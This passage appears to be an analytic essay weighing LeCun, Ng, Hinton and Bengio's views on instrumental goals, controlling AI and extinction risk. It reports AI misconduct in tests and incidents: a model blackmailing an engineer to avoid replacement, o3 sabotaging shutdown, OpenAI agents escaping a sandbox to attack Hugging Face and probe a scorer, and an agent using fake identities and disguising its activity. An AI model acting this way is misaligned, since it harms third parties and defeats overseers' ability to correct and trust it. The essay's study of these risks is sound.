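LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador replied to such fears in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution, as clever primates used their intelligence to rise in the group. In their view, intelligence doesn't create that drive any more than horns do. Orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Among the animals they discuss, LeCun and Zador think dominance-seeking follows testosterone more closely than intelligence. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it."

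Bostrom would agree with much of this, since he also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. But he concludes that we can't count on a superintelligence to be kind, while LeCun and Zador conclude from nearly the same premise that it won't be hostile. Their article is a good answer to anyone who imagines a machine that craves power, but it has much less bearing on Omohundro's robot, which seeks control only in order to play chess.

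### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds made this objection. Russell, Bengio and Zador joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance $q$ that a person will switch the robot off before it finishes, but the robot can press a button that disables the person first. Fetching the coffee is worth 1, so the robot's expected reward is $1-q$ if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button however small $q$ is, although nobody gave it hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct.

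LeCun and Zador both thought this left out what would happen in practice. Let $c$ be a penalty that the designers attach to disabling the person, and let $r$ be the chance that doing so provokes other people into stopping the robot. The robot now presses the button only if

$$1 - r - c > 1 - q, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > r + c$$

LeCun mainly replied that designers would obviously make $c$ large. He said he understood the argument, but he dismissed the idea that people able to build a superintelligent machine would be "ridiculously stupid" about its objectives, and he did so again in 2023. Zador thought $r$ would be large, because people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. His point weakens as the machine becomes more capable, because retaliation threatens it less.

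Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have many alternatives to killing people, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. The forcefield is also a problem for LeCun's reply, because a penalty for harming people would not discourage it. Designers would have to think of every harmful shortcut, since the robot needs to find only one they missed.

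LeCun also said that the robot's interest in survival ends when it delivers the coffee, and that people can turn it off then. That is true of a single cup, but a system that runs a power grid never finishes its job. He called instrumental goals much weaker than built-in ones, although people often spend most of their lives earning money, which is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone. If something did go wrong, he said, people could correct the machine's objective, attack it physically or build a second machine to neutralize it.

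Russell and LeCun even drew different lessons from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier. To Russell, this proved that clever people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. LeCun thought it showed how people normally correct such mistakes, since the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective. Bengio worried that this kind of correction might not keep working. More capable agents can exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage with it, which leaves less time to react.

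LeCun also suggested building equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other AI systems, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs." In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Bengio's group introduced in 2014, one network, the generator, produces outputs such as images, and another, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing the same thing over and over. In other words, a system trained hard enough against an imperfect discriminator learns to produce whatever the discriminator accepts.

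LeCun mainly attacked the last of the argument's four steps, because he thought people would routinely prevent the danger. He also denied that the first step applied to the AI of 2019. He said that essentially no system was autonomous, since developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Zador doubted that attacking people would usually be the best means to a robot's goal. Bengio didn't reject any of the steps. He thought it reasonable to hope that people would learn to give machines the right values, but he wasn't sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not.

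Russell wanted to change the first step. He argued that designers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want, instead of machines that pursue a fixed, known objective. He and three colleagues had shown in 2016 how this could make a robot accept an off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −2. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.4$. If it first shows the plan to the owner, who will switch it off if the plan is bad, the expected value is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. This works only if the owner can recognize a bad plan and the robot remains uncertain, and neither is guaranteed when the robot is much smarter than the owner.

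### Bengio's routes to a dangerous goal

By May 2023 Bengio had moved closer to Russell's view. In a blog post that month, he described several ways an AI could develop a goal that would be catastrophic for people.

The simplest way an AI system could get a goal that conflicts with ours is for someone to give it one on purpose. Bengio had in mind people driven by hatred, a cult or a psychotic episode, who are rare and at present seldom have the means to kill on a large scale. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Bengio, mentions Chaos-GPT, a chatbot-based agent that somebody had already instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity. LeCun's point that designers would have to be stupid to let this happen doesn't address this case, because such a person would be doing it deliberately.

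A developer with good intentions could also specify a goal badly. Bengio imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change without making clear enough what counts as harm, and the AI designing a virus that kills much of the population. He compared this to how society wants corporations to provide useful goods but can only enforce something closer to "maximize profit within the law," and corporations exploit the difference. He thought a small difference between what people want and what they specify matters more when the system following the rule is much more capable than the people who wrote it.

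His third route is the argument from instrumental goals. An AI might, for example, turn most of the planet into computing infrastructure to work better on a task nobody objected to.

The last is competition. Companies and armies have reason to prefer systems that act with less supervision, and developers copy whatever works. Making many small changes and copying the most successful versions is a form of natural selection. If so, LeCun and Zador were wrong to treat AI as exempt from evolution. But selection by customers need not produce the same result as selection in the wild. People bred wolves into dogs by choosing the tame ones, and they may well choose obedient AI for the same reason. The result depends on whether buyers can tell an obedient system from one that behaves well only when watched.

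Bengio's FAQ has a formula that combines the deliberate and accidental routes. If $P_B$ is the probability that someone intentionally gives a superhuman AI a catastrophic goal, and $P_C$ the probability that someone makes it dangerously misaligned without meaning to, then the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - P_B)(1 - P_C)$$

If the accidental and deliberate routes to conflicting goals each had a 30% chance of occurring (an invented number), independently of each other, the chance of at least one occurring would be 51%. If LeCun persuaded Bengio that the accidental routes were impossible, that chance would fall only to 30%. Bengio could therefore give up the whole argument from instrumental goals and still be seriously worried.

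### Hinton on subgoals

Hinton first made the argument publicly in May 2023, when he told the BBC about a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to create their own subgoals, one of which might be to get more power, as Fortune reported. By the end of that month, his argument no longer depended on a malicious person. In a New Statesman interview, he agreed that nobody knew the motives of existing AI systems, if they had any, but he expected such systems to seek control to reach the goals people gave them. "There’s a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control," he told Rothman that year. In August 2025 he named staying alive as another subgoal, according to Mediafax's *Care este singura modalitate prin care omenirea poate supraviețui superinteligenței artificiale?*.

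In September 2026, Hinton was more careful about how such a system might go wrong. Ma reports his example of an AI asked to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. Hinton said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. He therefore doesn't think a superintelligence would take its instructions too literally, so he is less worried about the climate example than Bengio was in 2023.

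Hinton still worries about a system that understands people perfectly well and takes control anyway, "because that’s the way to get stuff done." Bengio likewise wrote in his FAQ that an AI that understands what we want won't necessarily do it. A con artist, for example, understands what his victims want. But if developers can train a system to care about what people mean, its understanding becomes a safeguard. Hinton complains that they haven't done so, and that the systems' main concern at present "is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

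### Ng's hammer

Ng objects to talking about AI as if it had a will. In New Delhi in October 2026, he said that if a person dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer (NDTV Profit, 2026). He wants people to "hold the humans that are driving the AI responsible," and he warned that companies have an incentive to blame a rogue AI. He also said it made no sense to him to "ascribe AI with a soul" when a single company largely controls the agents in question.

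Ng's comparison is sound as a point about responsibility. A company that releases an agent should answer for the damage the agent does, just as it would for a badly built bridge. The comparison is less convincing as a reason not to expect dangerous goals. Agents choose the steps between a request and its result, which a hammer doesn't do, and developers sell them for that ability. Omohundro's argument also doesn't require an AI to have a soul, as Russell's coffee robot shows. For the comparison to count against that argument, Ng would have to show that agents take only the steps their users have in mind, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took steps that nobody at OpenAI intended.

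Ng's comparison best fits the case where someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, because the danger then comes from the person using the tool. But the threat of being held responsible is more likely to restrain a company than someone who wants a catastrophe.

### Tests of self-preserving behavior

Until 2025, people argued about instrumental goals mostly with thought experiments. Then researchers began to report that language models in tests acted to avoid being shut down or replaced.

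Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84% of runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails described the new model as sharing its values. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies and found blackmail rates as high as 96%.

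Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when Palisade's instructions didn't mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade explicitly told the model to allow it. *Instrumental Convergence*, an unsigned compilation of research, reports a resistance rate of over 90% for xAI's Grok 4.

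One objection is that the tests invite this behavior. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and an email about an affair next to one about the replacement reads like the setup of a thriller. A model trained on human stories may continue this one as an author would. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared such studies to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in the animals' behavior.

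Anthropic has some evidence against the simplest form of this objection. When Claude wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test, it used blackmail in 6.5% of runs. When it wrote that the situation was real, the rate was 55%. We would expect the opposite if the model had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction. This evidence is only suggestive, because what a model writes about a situation may not determine its behavior. But even if the model had only been imitating a character, a blackmail email sent from a real account would do the same harm.

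Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the shutdown test more closely in 2025. They suspected that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting. Palisade later tried clearer instructions too, and some models still resisted.

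These results give both sides some support. With no instruction about shutdown, o3 behaved much as Omohundro would have predicted, and apparently for the reason he gave, since being shut down would keep it from finishing the task. One clear instruction was enough to stop this behavior, which is consistent with what LeCun had said about safeguards. The two sides still disagree about whether such instructions will keep working in more capable systems and in situations that the people writing them didn't foresee.

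In more recent cases, models have often used unwanted means to reach some other goal, rather than trying to preserve themselves. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had, without prompting, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026). Hinton told reporters that week that he expected "more and more complex intentions" as systems became smarter. In a blog post quoted on the World Economic Forum's podcast, Bengio listed self-preservation among the behaviors that leading models already show. That accurately describes the tests, but they don't show that a model has a wish to survive that lasts from one task to the next.

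### What the 2023 chatbots could show

None of these results existed when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. In early 2023 they had a chatbot that answered questions and then stopped. LeCun's 2019 description of a system trained in advance, with no objective to pursue afterwards, still fitted ChatGPT fairly well.

A few incidents hinted that language models could have goals that conflict with ours. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, told a student that it would probably choose its own survival over his, because it had a duty to serve its users. This reasoning follows the instrumental argument, but the chatbot could only write, and its training text contained many stories about machines that put their own survival first. The group that later became METR tested an early GPT-4 for power-seeking and found it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources.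 In one test, with some help from the researchers, the model got a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out of a website by claiming to have poor eyesight. Nobody had told it to lie, so the model had at least found an objectionable means to a goal it had been given.

Bengio also noted that people had found ways around ChatGPT's training against harmful answers within months, which suggested that developers couldn't reliably instill the behavior they wanted. He also cited AutoGPT, which had easily turned a chatbot into an agent. In his FAQ, he argued that AI with goals was nothing new, since systems trained by reinforcement learning already had them.

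The chatbots were also evidence against such a conflict. For years, people had illustrated the danger with machines that took a request literally and ignored everything left unsaid. ChatGPT usually interpreted casual requests as people intended. Someone who had mainly feared that machines would misunderstand us had reason to worry less in 2023, and Hinton's carbon dioxide example suggests that he accepted this. Overall, a fluent and mostly obliging chatbot was about as likely whether or not later systems would seek control, so it should have changed opinions on that question very little.

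The four men disagreed about this more consistently than about understanding or dates. Hinton and Bengio think a capable system could develop dangerous goals without anyone intending it, while LeCun and Ng think this very unlikely. But most of that difference predates ChatGPT. Hinton had doubts about controlling a smarter machine by 2015. LeCun had rejected Russell's argument by 2019, and Bengio, who accepted it, was then still hopeful that researchers would solve the problem in time.

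LeCun and Hinton have also proposed similar remedies, despite their public quarrel. In October 2026 Hinton said that developers should make AI systems "so they really care about us," as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports. In 2019, LeCun had proposed that designers build protective terms into a machine's objective and keep training it to behave well. Hinton says nobody knows how to do this, while LeCun expected it to be much easier than teaching people to behave, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

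## Whether controlling AI is an ordinary engineering problem

LeCun has developed the protective terms he proposed in 2019 into a design he calls objective-driven AI. It is the most specific account either skeptic has given of how people could control a very capable machine. He and Ng also argue more broadly that engineers will make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe, by finding and fixing faults. Hinton and Bengio doubt that either approach will work on a system smarter than the engineers.

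### LeCun's objective-driven design

The design extends the planning method from LeCun's 2022 paper, in which a system uses a world model to test actions before taking any. The system scores each imagined plan with a task objective, which measures how far the result would be from what the user asked for, and with guardrails, which measure how much harm the plan would do along the way. Users choose the task, but engineers build in the guardrails, which neither users nor the system can change.

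For each plan, the world model predicts the situations $s_1, \dots, s_T$ that would follow, and the system adds up the cost. It takes the first action of the cheapest plan it can find and then plans again. If $D$ is the distance from the task and $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are the guardrails, the cost is

$$D(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ R_1(s_t) + \dots + R_k(s_t) \right]$$

Each guardrail is zero when a situation is safe and very large when it isn't. One of LeCun's examples is a household robot that must not swing its arm while it is holding a kitchen knife and people are nearby. With invented numbers, the robot might compare these plans for putting the knife away:

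| Plan | Distance from the task | Guardrail penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the knife past the person | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait for the person to move | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot waits whatever the user says, because the guardrail is part of every calculation it makes. Developers instead train language models on examples of refusing harmful requests, and users keep finding wordings that the examples didn't cover. In the April 2023 broadcast with Ng, LeCun said that future AI would not follow the same blueprint as ChatGPT and would be much more controllable. By October 2026 he was also defending the existing method. 박 reports him saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

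The design would be a real improvement if it worked, but it would only guarantee that the system avoids what the guardrails measure. The robot is safe if its world model correctly predicts where the knife will go and the guardrail recognizes a person. Engineers can probably manage that, but it is much less clear how they would write a guardrail against manipulating people, since a good teacher and a con artist both change what people believe.

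Nobody has yet built an objective-driven system with general ability close to that of the leading language models, so LeCun has different reasons for not fearing future and present systems. He expects future ones to have a different design, and he thinks present ones are too weak to dominate anybody. Neither reason applies if companies turn language models into dangerously capable agents before his alternative is ready.

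### Bengio's goal and safety rule

In his 2024 essay, Bengio argues that people who tell him not to worry can't offer a method for reliably controlling even current general-purpose AI. Engineers design how a model learns, not how it behaves, and what it learns is too complex for them to check for hidden intentions.

Bengio also explains why written rules may not help. Suppose people give an AI a goal G and a safety rule S. They can't fully specify what they would find unacceptable, so S is only an approximation, probably in ordinary language, with several possible readings. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting all of them, nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, it has to search for a plan that achieves G and satisfies S on some reading, and this search will tend to find loopholes. He compares the AI to a team of lawyers who maximize a company's profit while keeping to the letter of the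 law.

A system that searches through more plans is more likely to find one that passes the safety check but does serious harm. Suppose one plan in a million (an invented figure) is like this. A system that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a system that considers 10 million will almost certainly find one. The system will choose the harmful plan only if that plan achieves the goal better than the harmless ones do, so Bengio's argument applies mainly to goals that are hard to achieve honestly.

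A slightly wrong guardrail is a serious problem for LeCun's design, which searches for the plan that best meets its objectives. The search will favor plans that exploit the mistake. This argument is weaker against present language models, because they often interpret vague instructions sensibly and developers can train them to follow the spirit of a rule. But as Bengio and Hinton both point out, a system can understand what people meant and still not do it.

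Legislators close each legal loophole after lawyers exploit it. Bengio doubts that people will be able to do this many times with a superintelligence.

### Hinton's proposal to build AI that cares

Hinton thinks it is a mistake to rely on keeping a superintelligence obedient. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Nicholas Thompson raised LeCun's view that AI would turn against people only if someone designed bad intentions into it. Hinton replied that an agent would work out for itself that power and survival are valuable. He wanted international research institutes to study how to train AI to be benevolent.

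At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times interview in which he explained his reasoning. Technology leaders imagine AI as a personal assistant, but Hinton asks how anyone would stay in charge of an assistant much smarter than they are. The only example he knows of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He had used the same comparison in 2015 to explain his pessimism, but by 2025 he was using it as a model for a solution.

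Hinton argued in Las Vegas that most AIs with a maternal instinct wouldn't want to get rid of it, because they wouldn't want people to die. An AI that merely obeys a rule has no such reason to keep the rule. But Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build the instinct.

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years. He described guardrails as the machine equivalent of animal instincts, and said the most important ones should be empathy and submission to humans.

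But empathy and submission can conflict. A mother who cares about her child will stop it from running into the road, whatever the child wants. Hinton's AI would presumably overrule people for their own good, while LeCun's would do as it was told. Hinton accepts an AI being in charge if it is kind, but LeCun doesn't think people will ever have to accept that. Both proposals also face Bengio's problem, because engineers would have to turn "care" or "empathy" into something a training program can measure.

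### The comparison with aviation

Ng doesn't claim that anybody can control AI perfectly. He told his audience in New Delhi in October 2026 that engineers can't control airplanes perfectly either, but have learned to control them "pretty well" by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. NDTV Profit also quotes him as saying, "we are now in the middle of that process with AI."

According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul the same month that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. In the 2023 broadcast, he had said there was "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, and to stop a product if a small trial showed real harm. Ng pointed to progress engineers had already made, such as ChatGPT producing much less toxic text than GPT-3.

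Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has calculated that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Many of the safety improvements followed crashes. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal split. They identified metal fatigue as the cause, and manufacturers changed how they designed and tested aircraft.

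This kind of repair works under four conditions:

- People survive the failure in large enough numbers to fix its cause.
- They notice it.
- They can work out why it happened.
- The system doesn't work against the people repairing it.

The Comet airliner met all of these conditions. The crashes killed 56 people but didn't threaten anyone's ability to investigate, and a metal airframe can't hide its cracks to avoid repair.

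The two sides disagree most about whether humanity would survive the failures that engineers learn from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 50 serious faults, that engineers can find each one only by letting it cause a failure, and that each failure has a 1% chance of being one humanity can't recover from. The chance of getting through all 50 is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If the risk per failure is 0.01%, the chance is 99.5%. The risk is zero for aircraft failures, and Ng and LeCun treat it as practically zero for AI failures too.

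In 2023, Ng contrasted AI with genetic research. He thought biologists had been right to adopt containment rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, because no government can shut off a pathogen once it has escaped, but he argued that governments can make companies shut down their servers. This is a good argument about a model that runs only on its owner's computers, but it doesn't work for the freely downloadable models that he and LeCun defend, since nobody can recall every copy.

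They also disagree about whether AI would work against the people trying to fix it. LeCun sees no reason it would unless someone designs it badly, while Hinton and Bengio expect a capable system to protect its goals from interference. The answer affects the other conditions too, because failures are harder to notice and understand if the system hides them. Bengio also doubts that engineers can understand what a neural network has learned, a question the skeptics have said less about.

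Hinton prefers to compare AI with medicine. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, showed that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it." Doctors eventually identified the cause and governments withdrew the drug, so the problem was fixed in Ng's sense, but only after the drug had harmed thousands of children.

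### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require finding and exploiting flaws in software. Marcus notes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the company had disabled safeguards its public products would have had. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the BBC that his company had faced 17,000 attacks in a very short time and had contained the breach without knowing its source, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

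OpenAI and METR published reports in August. METR took no payment for its investigation, which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) summarizes. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the test answers. METR found that they had already worked out a trick for recovering the answer to any ExploitGym task and seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

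People survived this failure easily, but it was harder to notice. The victim detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. Investigators reconstructed what had happened, but it took them more than a month, and they had to correct the first account of the motive.

An agent's use of fake identities during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute bears more directly on whether AI works against the people trying to fix it. Techdirt reports that when someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. It was probably only trying to complete its task, but airplane parts don't do anything similar.

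### Four readings of the attack

LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He is probably right that a better enclosure would have stopped the agents, and partly right that they did what people had asked. Marcus, who found the attack disconcerting, agrees that the system was following instructions and had not given itself a high-level goal. But OpenAI had not asked the agents to contact one another or attack another company. They chose to do both in pursuit of a goal people had given them, which is the kind of behavior Hinton and Bengio warn about.

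The attack also counts against LeCun's confidence in June 2023 that people were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, or sealed-off test environments (Fortune, 2023). It doesn't refute him, because OpenAI's agents were far from infinitely powerful. But he was relying on careful testing, and he himself said that OpenAI, one of the world's leading laboratories, had built its sandbox "horribly." The harm also came from a test, not a product, so the product-only regulation he recommended would not have covered it.

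Ng described the causes of the attack as "engineering problems to be solved" and credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously afterwards. He acknowledged that important work remained.

In The Indian Express's *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*, Bengio says controlled tests had shown for months that agents would cheat and deceive to reach unintended goals, and that the attack was a real-world case. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that he was attributing recklessness to the software instead of to the company that had failed to contain it. She is right about responsibility, but the two explanations are compatible, since better containment matters more if agents are likely to try to escape.

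Hinton told The Guardian, in an interview that Ajker Patrika reported in October, that a few years earlier people would have dismissed the idea of agents going rogue and learning to communicate when their designers thought they couldn't. This was his answer to people who said the agents had simply followed instructions. He granted that an agent that writes "Oh my God" is only imitating human language.

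Hinton also compared the attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports his prediction that AI's Chernobyl could come in 2026 or 2027, perhaps as a huge power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system. He expects people to recover from it and world leaders to come to their senses. He therefore agrees with Ng that people can learn from disasters they survive, but he doubts that they will survive all of them.

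The four readings lead to different expectations, although only Hinton has given a date:

| | What he expects | What would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Competent security prevents such incidents | Agents escape from enclosures that outside experts had judged sound |
| Ng | Failures continue, but repairs make them rarer and less harmful | The same failures keep recurring after repairs, or the damage grows |
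| Bengio | More autonomous attacks and other dangerous incidents if development continues on its present path | Incidents become rarer and milder as agents improve, without a change of path |
| Hinton | A much larger but recoverable disaster, possibly by the end of 2027 | No such disaster by then, especially if safety measures have changed little |

Ma reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of them after it added safeguards in response to the July attack. This fits Bengio's view best, since he had predicted more incidents, but it doesn't refute Ng, who expects many rounds of repair. LeCun could say that the new enclosure was also badly built, but the possibility of a good one is little reassurance if leading companies keep building bad ones.

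A longer record could show whether repairs are making agents safer. It would be weaker evidence of whether people could survive the failure of a system much more capable than those they had practiced on. Ng thinks they could, because he sees no way for such a failure to cause extinction.

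## Andrew Ng's search for a route to extinction

Ng already held that view in June 2023, and he spent the next few months asking people who disagreed what he had missed. "I have to admit, I don't get it," he said in a video on 5 June, six days after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. He asked whom he should talk to, and Lang (2023), in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*, passed the question on to LessWrong, a forum whose members had worried about superintelligence for years.

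Ng explained his doubts in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter in his newsletter. He wrote that new technologies had often set off panics. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings about AI a decade earlier. But he admitted that this time prominent scientists shared the fear. Because he respected Hinton and Bengio, he felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind," and he promised to report what he learned.

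### The conversation with Hinton

Within a week, Ng had talked to Hinton. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they agreed that AI researchers needed a consensus on the risks like the one climate scientists have on global warming. Hinton pointed out that when researchers disagree, other people can pick whichever opinion suits their agenda. He thought researchers should first settle whether chatbots understand what they are saying, and that agreeing on this would bring their views on the risks closer together.

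That idea did not hold for the two men themselves, who agreed that language models understand the world but still disagreed about extinction. Climate scientists also had more than a century of temperature measurements to work from, while AI researchers have no comparable record of what happens when machines become smarter than people.

### What Ng concluded

Ng reported his findings on 25 October, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. The people he had consulted said someone could use AI to make a bioweapon, or AI could drive humanity extinct without noticing, as people have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific." He also thought the fear was doing harm, because some high school students had become apprehensive about AI and didn't want to contribute to human extinction.

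On 6 December he took part in a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios." In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he said he had spoken with biologists and with many of the leading people who worried about catastrophe, and still saw no plausible path to extinction. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, made the opposite case at the same forum. He argued in his *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI.

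Ng proposed that experts estimate such risks by listing the steps to a catastrophe, giving each a probability and multiplying. He did this himself for an AI takeover in the next 100 years:

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 0.1% |
| Other leading systems don't raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1% |
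| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1% |

The product is Ng's figure of one in 10 million. Constantin presents it as Ng's odds of extinction from AI, but it covers only this route. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, though he believed the risk was "vanishingly small."

Because Ng shows his steps, a critic can object to a particular one. That is harder with Hinton's estimates, which come from gut feeling.

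Ng's estimate for the first step has to cover every leading system built in a century. If there are 500 of them (an invented number), his estimate holds only if each has no more than about a one in 500,000 chance of going rogue in this way. The second and third steps also depend on each other, because a system clever enough to get past the safeguards on nuclear weapons would probably also be good at hiding from other AI systems. If each of those two steps had a 30% chance, then even with Ng's estimate for the first, the overall chance would be about one in 11,000, or 900 times his figure.

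### The GPT-4 test

Ng's first number is so low because he thinks AI has already learned that people want it to obey the law and avoid harm. He described some evidence for this a week after the forum, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). Users can give GPT-4 functions, which are commands it can send to other software. Ng gave it a pretend function for starting a nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and mentioned that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never used the function and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign about climate change.

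This is decent evidence against the old fear that machines will take requests too literally. Hinton doesn't expect a really smart system to make that mistake either.

The test says less about how rare such a failure is. If $n$ independent attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

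with 95% confidence. Ng didn't give the number of attempts. If he made 100, a failure rate of 3% would still be compatible with his result, and that would be alarming in a system with millions of users.

More attempts would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show what a more capable system would do. Bengio reminded the same senators, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. Ng also offered GPT-4 an obviously monstrous option that nobody who understood the request would think helpful. Hinton and Bengio worry more about a long task in which gaining control would help the system succeed. A single nuclear launch in Ng's test would have proved that GPT-4 was dangerous, but the lack of one doesn't tell us whether later models are safe.

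Some of those successors have behaved worse. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in most runs of Anthropic's 2025 test, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026. Neither case involved anything like mass killing, and a 2026 model might well pass Ng's original test. But both are exceptions to the rule he drew from it, that models obey the law and avoid harm by default.

### Whether it is fair to ask for a route

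Ng has good reason to want details, because engineers can't test for a danger, and governments can't block it, until someone describes how it could happen. He asked the Senate to fund agencies that would work out realistic scenarios and discard the rest. Bengio partly agreed, telling WNYC Studios that the scenarios "haven't been sufficiently discussed and studied." Hinton told the New Statesman in June 2023 that his own pessimism came from intuition.

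Ng also said he could no more prove that AI won't kill everyone than prove that radio waves from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. He can't be expected to prove a negative, but the comparison makes the danger seem more arbitrary than it is, because several companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people.

The usual reply to Ng's demand is an analogy with chess. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which he has used since 2008, an amateur playing Garry Kasparov can be confident of losing but can't say which moves will beat him, because he would have to play as well as Kasparov to know that.

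Chess ratings show why that confidence is justified. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A chess player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1%. This prediction doesn't depend on knowing the moves, but it does depend on ratings calculated from a huge record of games between players of different strengths. Nobody has a similar record of contests between humanity and a superhuman AI, so predictions about their outcome don't warrant the same confidence.

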